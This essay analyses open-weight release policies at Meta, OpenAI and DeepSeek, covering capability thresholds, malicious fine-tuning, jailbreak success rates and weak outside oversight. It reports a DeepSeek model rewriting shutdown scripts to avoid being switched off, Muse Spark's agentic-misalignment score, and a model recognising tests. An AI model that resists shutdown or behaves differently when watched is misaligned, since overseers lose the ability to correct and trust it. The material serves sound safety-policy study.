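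The procedure is most precise for hacking. Meta begins with capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model must exploit a flaw in a computer system to find hidden text, and allows ten tries at each. If the model solves fewer than 75% of the puzzles in every category, Meta rates the risk moderate or lower. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates the risk high and holds back deployment until it has finished harder tests. A model that is fairly weak at hacking can reach this threshold, because succeeding on only 13% of individual tries would be enough to solve about 75% of such puzzles within ten tries.

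In those harder tests, Meta would confirm the high rating if, for example, the model broke into a realistic company network from start to finish without setting off a standard alarm, or if it exploited a critical flaw in widely used software. Meta could still rate a model moderate if it solved every simple puzzle but set off an alarm in every realistic network, even though such a model might save a skilled criminal a lot of time.

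Meta's figures for biological weapons concern refusals. Its example standard would require a model to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, a set of questions whose answers could help someone develop such weapons, and at least 40% of the time under a typical range of attacks. A model could therefore answer unsafely more than half the time under attack and still meet the example standard, although Meta says it may raise the figures where the risk is greater.

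These standards are hard to apply to published weights. If Meta rates a model's risk as high, it must show that safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. But the attacker it has to consider can train away the model's refusals, and Meta's other safeguards run on its own servers, so they don't protect a downloaded copy. The standards therefore seem to forbid publishing the weights of a high-risk model unless Meta has a safeguard that survives retraining. Withholding the weights is then the simplest way to reduce the risk, since it keeps the model away from that attacker.

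"Deploy with mitigations" therefore amounts to a rather strict rule for open releases, if Meta follows its own account of the attacker. Meta has some freedom in how it follows that account, since it keeps no fixed set of tests and may consider how much money, computing power or laboratory equipment an attacker would need.

### Who applies the rules

Alexandr Wang, Meta's Chief AI Officer, oversees all testing and mitigation and also leads the laboratory that builds the models. The Director of Alignment and Risk, who carries out the assessments, works under him. One passage of the framework lets either of them approve a deployment, while another calls for Wang's approval. The framework gives no outside body the power to stop a release.

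Meta has some internal checks. It keeps certain safety tests away from the teams that train its models, so that they cannot tune a model to pass them. The board oversees compliance, and Meta promises to protect employees who report breaches in good faith. But those reports go to Wang and the Director as well as to internal governance staff, and an employee who thought Wang or the Director had approved a dangerous release might hesitate to report it.

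Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations object to developers setting and judging their own release conditions, and Meta's arrangement is a clear example. Zuckerberg, by contrast, argued in October that the individual laboratory should be responsible for a model's safety, according to The Irish Times' *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta has reached AI ‘frontier’* (2026). The laboratory knows its own models best, but it also has a stake in the decision, and at Meta the person who signs off on the risk has an interest in shipping the product.

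### Muse Spark in April

At launch, Meta said Muse Spark remained within safe margins in every category of risk, according to Help Net Security's *Meta’s Muse Spark takes AI a step closer to personal superintelligence* (2026). However, in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, Meta rated the model high for chemical and biological risk before safeguards. It had not shown that the model would enable an attack, but it could not rule out that public use would materially contribute to one. With safeguards, Meta rated the risk moderate or lower and approved the model for use in its chatbot, Meta AI.

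That approval did not extend to publishing the weights. Meta relied on refusals, systems that detect and deter persistent misuse, and monitoring of suspicious users over time. A downloaded copy would have lacked the last two. Muse Spark refused or answered safely 98.0% of the time on BioTIER, compared with 75.4% for GPT-5.4, but Meta measured this on the whole hosted system. In a wider test of banned requests, an automated attacker that adapted its approach over several messages succeeded 44.6% of the time against Muse Spark, compared with 31.7% against Claude Opus 4.6.

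The report also shows how much the change of baseline mattered. Meta compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open-source models on tests of the obstacles to an attack.

| Obstacle tested | Muse Spark | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Carrying out an operation | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

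Model A did better than Muse Spark on biological threats, equally well on carrying out an operation, and worse on chemical threats. Under the 2025 rules, Meta could have argued that publishing Muse Spark would add little, at least in biology, to what anyone could already download. That argument no longer changes the rating under the April rules.

Muse Spark was well behind its rivals at hacking. It solved 65.4% of the puzzles in the Cybench test on the first try, compared with 93.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. It solved none of the ten scenarios in CyScenarioBench, a harder test. Meta rated the risks from hacking and from loss of control as moderate or lower.

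Muse Spark narrowly met one of the framework's example limits for loss of control, a score of at most 50% on a test of agentic misalignment, which includes behaviour such as resisting shutdown in staged situations. It scored 47.7%, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 0%. Meta published the limit on the day it launched the model, after it had run its tests, so it could have set the limit to fit the result, though the timing does not show that it did.

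In independent testing, Apollo Research found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model Apollo had seen. A model that recognises a test may behave unusually well during it. Meta investigated and found that this affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous abilities or the decision to launch.

The biological finding fits Wang's remark in June that such risks are harder to reduce once the weights are published. But that may not have been the original reason for keeping Muse Spark closed. In February, The Decoder's *Meta's internal memo signals AI comeback after rocky year* mentioned rumours that Meta would move away from open releases with a model code-named Avocado, which Business Novinite's *Meta разработи първия си AI модел за 14 млрд. долара* identifies as Muse Spark. Meta had finished only the first phase of the model's training when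 the rumours appeared, so the final safety tests had not yet been run.

Rumours are weak evidence, and Meta's staff may have seen early signs of danger. But at the launch, The Decoder suggested a commercial motive, noting that Meta's enormous spending had to start paying for itself. Meta could have wanted to keep the model closed for that reason and then found that its safety rules also supported doing so. Wang said at the same time that Meta planned to open-source future versions, so he did not treat the obstacle as permanent.

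### From Muse Glimmer to Muse Spark Open

We can learn little about the rules from Muse Glimmer, the smaller model whose weights Meta published in August. If it was weaker than Muse Spark in biology and took less than 10^26 operations to train, it might not have counted as a frontier model under the April framework, and Meta could have published it without applying the three levels.

Muse Spark Open is a much better test. It is based on Muse Spark 1.2, which followed version 1.1. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* announced that earlier version on 9 July as "a significant upgrade" to the original. Unless the improvements made the model worse at biology, version 1.2 was at least as capable as a model that Meta had rated high without safeguards, and was therefore a frontier model under the April rules. Under those rules, a modified model is also presumed to keep the original's rating unless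 the changes are material, in which case Meta must reassess it.

When Meta published the weights on 15 October, it said it had given the model additional safety training because open weights raise their own concerns. It reported strong safeguards in the risk categories it measured and said the model had "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". It put detailed results in a model card and promised a full evaluation report soon.

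Extra safety training is the only change Meta offered in response to the danger of open weights, and it is not enough by itself. Unless Meta found a more durable method than refusal training, the safeguard would fail against the attacker that Meta, in its framework, tells testers to consider for an open release. Filtering the training data could be more durable, but Meta already listed filtering among its protections in April, and Muse Spark still rated high.

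The release could still have followed the framework. Meta might have retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible and found that even this version could not contribute substantially to an attack. The model received its April rating because Meta had not ruled out danger, and better tests over the next six months could have done so. The release would be consistent with the framework if the full report contains such a result. But if the report shows that Meta lowered a high rating mainly because the model refused more often, Meta would have counted a safeguard that anyone with the weights can remove.

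Lack of hardware would not convincingly justify a lower rating, because Meta advertised that two Apple Mac Studio computers, with a terabyte of memory between them, can run the whole model. Retraining it would take more equipment, but only one group has to do it.

Meta's rules may also have changed. In October it referred to a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework" instead of the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, and the announcements of Muse Spark Open and Muse Wonder don't make clear whether this is a new version or only a new name. The Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models* gives a small hint of wider scope. It lists radiological and nuclear misuse among the dangers that Muse Wonder's safeguards address, and in April Meta had left both out of its thresholds, saying they needed more research. But a company can add safeguards without changing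 its thresholds. Any judgement of the October releases against the April text is therefore provisional.

By October, stronger open-weight models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 had also become available. This made the release less dangerous in practice, although under the April framework the availability of rivals' models does not change what counts as a harm. Meta also had a better model to sell, Muse Wonder, so it had less to lose commercially by publishing an older one than it would have had by publishing Muse Spark in April.

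The report's timing is a problem regardless of its contents. Meta's framework calls for a report "in a timely manner" in connection with a release, and for a prompt update when a closed model becomes open. The Muse Spark report is dated 20 days after the launch. A delay that long matters more when the weights are published, because the release cannot be undone if outsiders find a mistake in the analysis.

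### Muse Wonder

Meta said in *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) that it trains, tests and releases its most capable models under the new framework, and again promised further safety results soon. It did not attribute the closed release to those tests. That month, Wang gave security and performance as his general reasons, but performance is unrelated to the dangers in the framework.

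Muse Wonder may well be too dangerous to publish under Meta's rules. It is more capable than Muse Spark, which rated high, and The Free Press Journal reports that Meta described the new model's safeguards as the company's strongest yet. The larger version, Muse Wonder Full, scored 56 on Artificial Analysis's then-current Intelligence Index, two points behind the leader. But Meta also had commercial reasons to withhold the weights, since it was selling the model to businesses, in competition with Anthropic and OpenAI.

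Muse Wonder Full had no public API at launch, and only subscribers to Meta's coding product, Muse Code, could use it. This restriction looks like a step in a staged release, and it lets Meta confine the model to a product it controls. But it keeps out few attackers, because the qualifying plans reportedly started at $50 a month.

### Rules or other motives

If Meta based its decisions only on its framework, it would publish the weights of any model that passed and withhold the rest, regardless of how new each model was. A company guided only by commercial advantage would withhold its best model and publish smaller or older ones to win over developers. All four of Meta's decisions fit this commercial explanation. The framework is consistent with the decision on Muse Spark, and perhaps with the one on Muse Wonder, but it explains little about Muse Glimmer. It fits the decision on Muse Spark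 Open only if Meta has evidence about retraining that its announcement did not describe.

The rules may still stop Meta from publishing a model's weights. Meta treated publication as riskier than hosting when it gave Muse Spark Open extra training, and it waited six months after the first Muse Spark before publishing any version's weights. But there is no known case in which Meta clearly wanted to publish a model and its framework prevented it. Muse Spark comes closest, based on Wang's remarks in June, but the February rumours leave room for doubt.

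A better test may come when Muse Wonder is no longer Meta's best model, because Meta would then have less to lose commercially by publishing its weights. Zuckerberg said at Muse Wonder's launch that Meta was "already working on the next step up", The Irish Times reports. If Meta had rated the model high for biological risk and was still withholding the weights once it had a better one, the framework would be the most likely explanation.

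## OpenAI's worst-case tests before releasing gpt-oss

Meta's framework calls for testers to retrain a model in dangerous subjects before the company publishes its weights, but Meta reported no results from such a test when it released Muse Spark Open. OpenAI ran this kind of test on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models it released on 5 August 2025, and published the method and most of the results. Even after OpenAI retrained the model to be more dangerous, it stayed below the danger level in the company's safety policy and could do little that existing open-weight models could not. These findings justified the release fairly well, despite a thin margin in biology, but OpenAI's best models of 2026 would fail the same test.

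### Why OpenAI retrained its own model

Developers had usually judged the danger of an open-weight model by how often it refused harmful requests. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* points out that this tests only the published version, which a determined attacker will alter. OpenAI receives no data from people who run gpt-oss on their own machines, though its help page has a form for reporting harmful output.

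Sam Altman announced the release in March 2025, and in July OpenAI postponed it indefinitely over security concerns, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. Özcan and colleagues write that the delay was for additional safety tests. They also report that, since the release, people have published hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with its refusals removed, so OpenAI was right to expect this kind of attack.

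The researchers called their method malicious fine-tuning, in which a developer trains its own model further to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. They imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills, good training software and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

OpenAI trained the model in two parts, using reinforcement learning and its best in-house methods for both. First, it rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until the model almost never refused, which did little harm to its general abilities. It then made one version as good as it could at biology and another at hacking. The biology version practised using a web browser and answering specialist questions, including questions about mistakes in laboratory procedures. The hacking version practised on 264 capture-the-flag puzzles. OpenAI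 did not publish either version.

### What OpenAI wanted to know

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, tracks three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the "High" level if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. In biology, this means giving novices enough help to create known biological threats. The level above High is "Critical".

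OpenAI can still offer a High model to customers if its safeguards reduce the risk enough, but it cannot rely on safeguards in this way for a model whose weights it publishes. It treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed product that can browse the web and carry out tasks, as High in biology. It published the safety report on that product in July 2025, less than three weeks before it released gpt-oss.

The unmodified gpt-oss was below OpenAI's indicative limits for High in all three categories. OpenAI's model card then asks two further questions:

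1. Could an attacker retrain the model to reach High in biology or hacking?
2. Would publishing it significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology?

OpenAI did not retrain gpt-oss to be better at speeding up AI research, because it thought the model was far from the High threshold in that category and that a little more training was unlikely to change this.

To answer the first question, the researchers compared the retrained versions with human experts and with o3, a closed OpenAI model rated below High. To answer the second, they compared those versions with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

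### The scores

The table combines results from the model card and the research paper. The two documents report results for slightly different versions of gpt-oss, so small differences between models mean little.

| Test | Task | Expert score | Result for retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Written questions about the stages of making a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts and about level with the other open models |
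| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to find in print | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | Between the two expert scores and about level with o3 |
| ProtocolQA | Fixing errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | Below both expert scores and below o3 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Fixing errors in 52 unpublished procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below the experts and o3, but clearly above the other open models |
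| Professional hacking puzzles | Finding hidden text by exploiting a flaw | Not measured | 3 percentage points below o3 |
| Cyber range | Attacking five simulated networks | Not measured | No network solved without help |

Retraining made gpt-oss much better at several biology tests, partly because it stopped refusing and partly because it knew more or could look things up. It could answer difficult written questions, but it was worse than experts at working out why a laboratory procedure had failed. It also could not read images, which makes it less useful to someone who needs help interpreting what they see in a dish or under a microscope.

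Retraining barely improved gpt-oss's hacking. The original model never refused the hacking tests, so removing refusals didn't help, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

An attacker could also let the model try repeatedly. The researchers estimated that it would need about 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. That might be practical for a well-funded group searching a copy of some software for flaws, but it would be much riskier against a live system, where hundreds of failed attempts could alert the owner.

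### Whether the model was really below High

OpenAI's first answer was that the retrained gpt-oss was below High because it was weaker than o3, which was also below High. The company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews such evidence, agreed that neither retrained version had reached High.

The evidence that the retrained gpt-oss is less capable than o3 is solid for hacking but weaker for biology, where "about as capable as o3, or slightly less" is a fairer summary. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four tests of its own. On average, the retrained model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. According to the model card, SecureBio also found the model less reliable and less thorough than o3.

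The claim that o3 was below High depended heavily on one test, ProtocolQA. METR, a non-profit that assesses dangerous abilities in AI models, notes in its October 2025 review of the study that o3 was close to the threshold. It had already beaten the experts on OpenAI's other three biology tests. One outside recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it reflects real laboratory work imperfectly, but OpenAI kept it because removing it would have left a large gap. Without it, o3 would have beaten the experts on every remaining original test, and OpenAI would have found o3's rating harder to defend.

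It makes sense to give the procedure tests so much weight, because a novice can look up a method but may need help working out why it failed. OpenAI created TroubleshootingBench partly in response to reviewers, using questions that the models could not have seen online. All the models scored below its expert baseline, which supports the same conclusion. Still, two tests of written answers are a narrow basis for judging how much a model would help someone in a laboratory.

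The retraining may also not have brought out everything the model could do. The researchers acknowledge that their datasets were small and their tools simple, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring the scientific documents they had filtered out. Published weights stay available while training methods improve, so someone in 2027 may get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI could in 2025. But few attackers had training methods as good as OpenAI's, and by 2027 they would probably start from a newer model.

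OpenAI had tried to make retraining less useful by filtering dangerous material from the training data and cutting some biology datasets to about half their usual share. But gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model trained without that cut, so halving the data did not noticeably reduce what the model knew. The researchers also suggest a more reassuring interpretation, that an attacker might not gain much quickly by adding biology data back. *Deep Ignorance* tested much more thorough filtering, so this result is only weak evidence about whether strict filtering works.

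### Whether it went beyond existing open models

OpenAI also concluded that publishing gpt-oss might slightly increase dangerous biological capabilities but would not significantly advance the frontier. On most biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model matched or nearly matched the unmodified gpt-oss. The retrained version was generally the strongest open model, but usually by a small margin.

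The comparison probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss would add, because OpenAI did not retrain its rivals' models. If malicious fine-tuning would also have improved DeepSeek's model, an attacker could already have had a more capable model than the scores showed. The main evidence against this is TroubleshootingBench, on which even the unmodified gpt-oss beat the other open models by a statistically significant margin.

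In its public summary of *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, OpenAI says only that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". The company had other reasons for releasing it. Altman told Fortune (2025) that he wanted to get AI "into the hands of the most people possible". The tests were more like a condition for the release than the reason for it.

### METR's review

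OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a researcher who studies AI hacking, to review its method. It gave them an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and some test records. The draft's preliminary results came from o4-mini, so the reviewers commented on the method before OpenAI had applied it to gpt-oss. They also met with the researchers, for one hour according to the model card.

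The scope was narrow. OpenAI asked for changes that concerned catastrophic risk, would improve the retraining or the tests, and could be made within 14 working days. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six of them as urgent:

- check the ProtocolQA results more carefully
- train the model on more material like ProtocolQA
- show how scores change when the model gets more attempts
- state what resources the imagined attacker has
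- separate refusals from real failures
- explain what makes a model High, and why ProtocolQA is part of that judgement

METR says OpenAI carried out the first five. The check on ProtocolQA mattered because an earlier version of the test had overestimated models' performance. OpenAI fixed the test and ran it again on all the models. It also used o3 to insert errors into laboratory procedures, then trained gpt-oss to find them. Both changes made the study more convincing on the skill that kept o3 below High.

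OpenAI met the sixth recommendation only in part. It explained why it used ProtocolQA but did not publish clear criteria for High. When METR asked again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how close gpt-oss came to the thresholds, or check that OpenAI did not adjust them after seeing the scores. The published baselines are also somewhat confusing, since 54% on ProtocolQA is the experts' consensus score in the model card but the 80th percentile in the paper.

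OpenAI reported that it had adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations. METR counts eight because it considers the one about criteria incomplete. The model card separately reports that OpenAI acted on 11 of 22 recommendations from all the reviewers, including nine of the 12 marked urgent. Besides keeping ProtocolQA, OpenAI declined two urgent requests. One was to let the model choose among several attempts in every test. OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected it to add little. The other was to measure how much an open model could help with tasks that closed models refuse. OpenAI answered that closed models rarely refused its harmless stand-in tasks, so the comparison would reveal little.

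METR did not judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights or assess the model's overall abilities, and OpenAI did not ask it whether the reasons for the thresholds were valid. The review also excluded attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own work and publishes the result, which someone else could misuse.

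METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and had to submit its review to OpenAI for approval. At OpenAI's request, it removed a reference to differences between an earlier draft and the published paper, but it says its conclusions did not change. The review is good evidence that outside criticism improved the study, but much weaker evidence that the release was safe. It also does not resolve Özcan and colleagues' complaint about oversight, because METR could advise OpenAI but had no power to stop the release.

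### How a comparison with open models loosens over time

OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with the open model DeepSeek R1-0528. During the study, Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2, and OpenAI added both to the comparison. In follow-up tests, the new models could compete with the retrained gpt-oss in biology. Their release strengthened the case for publishing gpt-oss, even though gpt-oss itself had not become any safer.

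Open models can become much more capable over many releases even if each release is only slightly better than the last. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 100 on a test of dangerous ability, and every developer follows a rule that allows it to publish a model scoring up to 5% higher than the best one already open. If each release reaches that limit, the first scores 105, the second about 110, and the tenth 100 × 1.05¹⁰, or about 163.

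Each developer can truthfully say that its own release is a small step, and a company that publishes only one of the ten models may feel little responsibility for their combined effect. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* warns that "a series of open-weight releases" could push the frontier to High or Critical without any single large jump.

OpenAI replies that it also applied an absolute threshold. If a model in the example becomes High at 150, the eighth release passes with a score of about 148. The ninth scores about 155, so the threshold blocks it even though it is only 5% better than the eighth. Some of OpenAI's reference points stay fixed as models improve, including the experts' scores and the High level for AI research, which OpenAI measures against what its own researchers could do in 2024.

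This is a good reply for gpt-oss because OpenAI asked both whether the model was below High and whether it would advance open models. The comparison was therefore an additional requirement and did not excuse a dangerous model. The objection is stronger when a developer relies mainly on comparison, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling. DeepSeek's release policy also has a moving reference point, since it defines its strictest level by the risks of the world's frontier models.

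But an absolute threshold stops the drift only if the company doesn't change it. Outsiders would struggle to notice a change in OpenAI's biology thresholds, because the numbers are private. OpenAI also describes its decisions as a "holistic process" based on test results, possible attacks and available safeguards. That flexibility is useful when a test turns out to be faulty, as ProtocolQA did, but it also lets OpenAI decide that a model slightly above the threshold is acceptable because an equally capable one is already public.

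### The same test on OpenAI's 2026 models

GPT-6 Astra would fail the first question even without retraining. 吴 (2026) reports in *OpenAI发布新款模型GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI launched it in September 2026 as its first model at the Critical level for hacking. By OpenAI's definition, a Critical model with suitable tools and access can, without step-by-step human guidance, find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them. A year earlier, gpt-oss and o3 could not break into any of OpenAI's five simulated networks without help.

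OpenAI limited access to some of Astra's hacking abilities and strengthened its monitoring before the launch. Neither measure would work if OpenAI published the weights. Astra would probably fail the second question too, at least for hacking, since no open-weight model had scored close to it on general tests by late 2026.

Some of OpenAI's cheaper models would probably fail as well. In its list of releases, OpenAI describes GPT-6.1 Sol as having "near-Astra intelligence" for coding, at a fifth of the price. Coding and hacking draw on many of the same skills, so Sol is probably at least High for hacking unless OpenAI has found a way to separate the two.

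The case of o3 is less clear. Its abilities are modest by 2026 standards, so releasing its weights would add little to what people can already download. But it was close to the High threshold in biology before any malicious fine-tuning, and training aimed at biology might push it over that threshold. OpenAI could therefore withhold the weights because of the threshold, even though o3 would pass the comparison with open models.

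The two parts of OpenAI's test will increasingly conflict in this way. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models can handle tasks of a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones. On hacking tasks, the UK AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months. If that lag holds, an open-weight model will match Astra's hacking between January and April 2027. From then on, releasing Astra's weights would not advance open models much, but Astra would still be Critical. In its two documents on gpt-oss, OpenAI treats both absolute and added risk as important but doesn't say which should prevail.

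It is also harder now for OpenAI to release a useful open model. In August 2025 it could release one that was below the High threshold and still among the best open models. If the best open models have since reached High, a new OpenAI model that stays below the threshold will be weaker than models people can already get for free.

The 2025 paper said that even small open models might reach the High threshold if progress continued, and that releasing them safely would then probably require new methods, such as ways to stop users from retraining a model for certain tasks. Without such methods, OpenAI would have to publish weaker models, change its thresholds or stop releasing open models.

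### What OpenAI has published since

OpenAI has released more weights since gpt-oss, but only for narrow purposes. In October 2025 it published two models that label content according to rules the user writes (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). A moderator could use them to decide which posts break a website's rules. They are fine-tuned versions of the two gpt-oss models, so publishing them added little to what people could already download.

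In 2026 OpenAI added a model that finds personal information in text so that users can remove it, according to LLM Reference's *OpenAI Privacy Filter Models by OpenAI* (2026). Anyone may use all three models commercially. None is a new general-purpose model that would test the release conditions.

OpenAI does not seem to have released a general-purpose successor to gpt-oss by early November 2026, 15 months after the model's release. Its list of releases from July to 4 November contains several new language models, all closed. The company publicly favoured open weights during this period. It signed the July letter, and News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026) reports that Altman said in August it would be "very, very bad" for one company or government to control AI.

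The gap could mean that OpenAI's threshold now rules out any open model worth releasing. It could equally mean that the company sees little to gain from another one, or that it is still working on one. OpenAI has not announced building a successor and withholding it after malicious fine-tuning. Such an announcement would be much better evidence that the threshold prevents releases. So far, the only general-purpose model known to have gone through the full test passed it.

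## Release conditions at DeepSeek, Google, xAI and other developers

DeepSeek had published the weights of nearly all its main models before it adopted a written limit on doing so in December 2026. The rule could decide whether the public gets a frontier model's weights, whereas it would change little at OpenAI, which keeps its best models closed anyway. However, DeepSeek's own staff make the decisive judgement, and the company's recent models have probably been too weak to trigger the rule. Google, xAI and Microsoft have policies that seem to rule out publishing the weights of a dangerous model, while Mistral, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have no known policy on this.

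### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek describes itself as "adhering to an open-source approach" in an account of its training methods. Its new policy keeps that commitment but adds conditions. IT之家 reported on 3 December that DeepSeek had posted a summary of the policy in the transparency centre on its website. The 12-page summary covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control.

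For each danger, DeepSeek compares a new model with the best open-weight models and with the world's frontier models, then assigns it to one of three levels:

- **L1.** The model is less capable than the best open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish its weights once it passes the usual safety tests.
- **L2.** The model matches or beats the best open-weight model but falls short of the frontier. DeepSeek must carry out a "red-line analysis", which compares the remaining risk with the most the company will accept. It must also apply strict protections, test the model without guardrails, consider a staged release and get explicit approval from an internal committee.
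- **L3.** The model matches or beats the frontier. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless the red-line analysis finds a documented safety margin, meaning that the remaining risk is comfortably below the limit.

A model could be at L1 for biology and L3 for hacking. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). DeepSeek could therefore publish a weakened model, and the public might never learn that a stronger one existed.

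A model's level can change when other companies release models. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on a hacking test and the best closed model scores 80. A DeepSeek model that scores 70 is at L2. If Moonshot publishes the weights of a model that scores 72 a month later, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval, although it is as dangerous as before. A model at L3 can likewise drop to L2 when a competitor's closed model scores higher. The levels therefore delay releases more than they prevent them, unless the red-line analysis sets a fixed limit.

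A model at L1 can also do harm. In October 2026, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. DeepSeek did not have the best open-weight model at the time, and its policy would let it keep publishing models like this one as long as someone else had published a stronger one.

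The policy recognises that risk can build up over many releases. 程 reports that DeepSeek will record both the risk a model adds by itself and its contribution to cumulative risk, along with the severity, likelihood and uncertainty of each harm. This is an improvement on rules that consider only the latest release. But L1 requires no red-line analysis, so it is unclear whether a large cumulative risk could stop the release of an L1 model.

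### Who judges the safety margin

DeepSeek's AI ethics committee oversees the policy. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. 刘 reports that it will invite outside experts "when necessary". A committee that includes lawyers and safety staff is probably harder to sway than a single executive, such as the Chief AI Officer who can approve releases at Meta. But all the regular members of DeepSeek's committee work for the company that wants to publish, and some of them build the models.

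DeepSeek has to document the safety margin in its internal records but does not have to publish it. 程 lists how to quantify the margin among the policy's main unsolved problems. Without a published minimum, the committee could accept a model whose estimated risk is half the limit or nine-tenths of it, and call the gap a margin in either case.

Outsiders should still learn more than they did when DeepSeek published V3.2 in December 2025 without reporting any safety tests. DeepSeek now promises that every general-purpose release will come with a model card that names the dangers tested, summarises the results, including any from outside testers, and explains the decision to release. Once the weights are public, anyone can run the same tests on DeepSeek's model and on rival open models to check roughly whether the company chose the right level, but they cannot check the margin this way.

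The test without guardrails is also easier to pass than the one OpenAI used on gpt-oss, which included malicious fine-tuning. DeepSeek switches off the filters that run on its servers, but 程, who describes the policy in detail, doesn't mention malicious fine-tuning. 刘 says every model that DeepSeek may publish must take the test, whereas 程 and IT之家 list it as a condition for L2.

### Whether the rule has held back a model

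DeepSeek is not known to have withheld a model under the policy, which was only days old in early December. The best evidence of how the policy would have applied to a recent model is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published a week before the policy. Concordia compared DeepSeek's August model, V4 Pro, with open-weight models from Z.ai and Moonshot and with OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol. V4 Pro was less capable of causing harm than the best open-weight models in all five areas Concordia tested. That would put it at L1, so DeepSeek could have published it under the policy.

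DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the assessment, but Concordia designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek could not change or veto the findings. Concordia also has a formal cooperation agreement with DeepSeek, according to Báo Mới's *DeepSeek lo ngại nguy cơ mất kiểm soát mô hình AI*. Concordia tested the model through an online service and did not retrain it, which is a more important limit. An attacker who downloaded the weights might elicit more capability than the tests did, though the same is true of the rival open models.

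Concordia warns that "lower dangerous capabilities do not necessarily mean lower deployment risk". Attackers who adapted their prompts cut V4 Pro's safety scores by about 40 to 65 points out of 100, and guardrails recovered between 18 and 47 points. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant tests without guardrails and in 12% with them. DeepSeek's levels depend mainly on a model's capabilities, so a poorly protected model can still be at L1.

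DeepSeek's newer V4.1 Flash is probably at L1 too. It scores 14 points below Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Intelligence Index, although general ability is only a rough guide to dangerous ability. DeepSeek's models could improve considerably before its own rule required more than ordinary tests.

### What the other developers' policies cover

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies that twelve companies had published by December 2025. The twelve include Google, xAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, but not Mistral, Alibaba, Tencent or Moonshot. Any of those last four may have unpublished rules or have adopted a policy since.

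A policy can restrict the publication of weights without mentioning it. The policies of Google, xAI and Microsoft all set conditions for halting a deployment when safeguards are too weak for a model's dangerous abilities. A developer cannot keep filters and monitoring on a copy that someone has downloaded, so publishing the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model would seem to break such a policy. A company could argue its way around this implied restriction, for example by claiming that rivals' open models had already made the danger unavoidable.

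| Developer | Condition on publishing weights | Who decides | Can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Explicit | Internal committee, at L2 and L3 | The level, roughly, but not the margin |
| Google | At least implied | Google | Partly, from safety reports and hosted models |
| xAI | At least implied | xAI | Partly, from hosted models |
| Microsoft | At least implied | Microsoft | Partly, from hosted models |
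| Nvidia | Weakly implied at most | Nvidia | The models, after release |
| Mistral | None known | Mistral | The models, after release |
| Alibaba | None known | Alibaba | Partly; its best model is only hosted |
| Tencent | None known | Tencent | Partly; two outside firms assessed Hy4 |
| Moonshot | None known | Moonshot | The models, after release |

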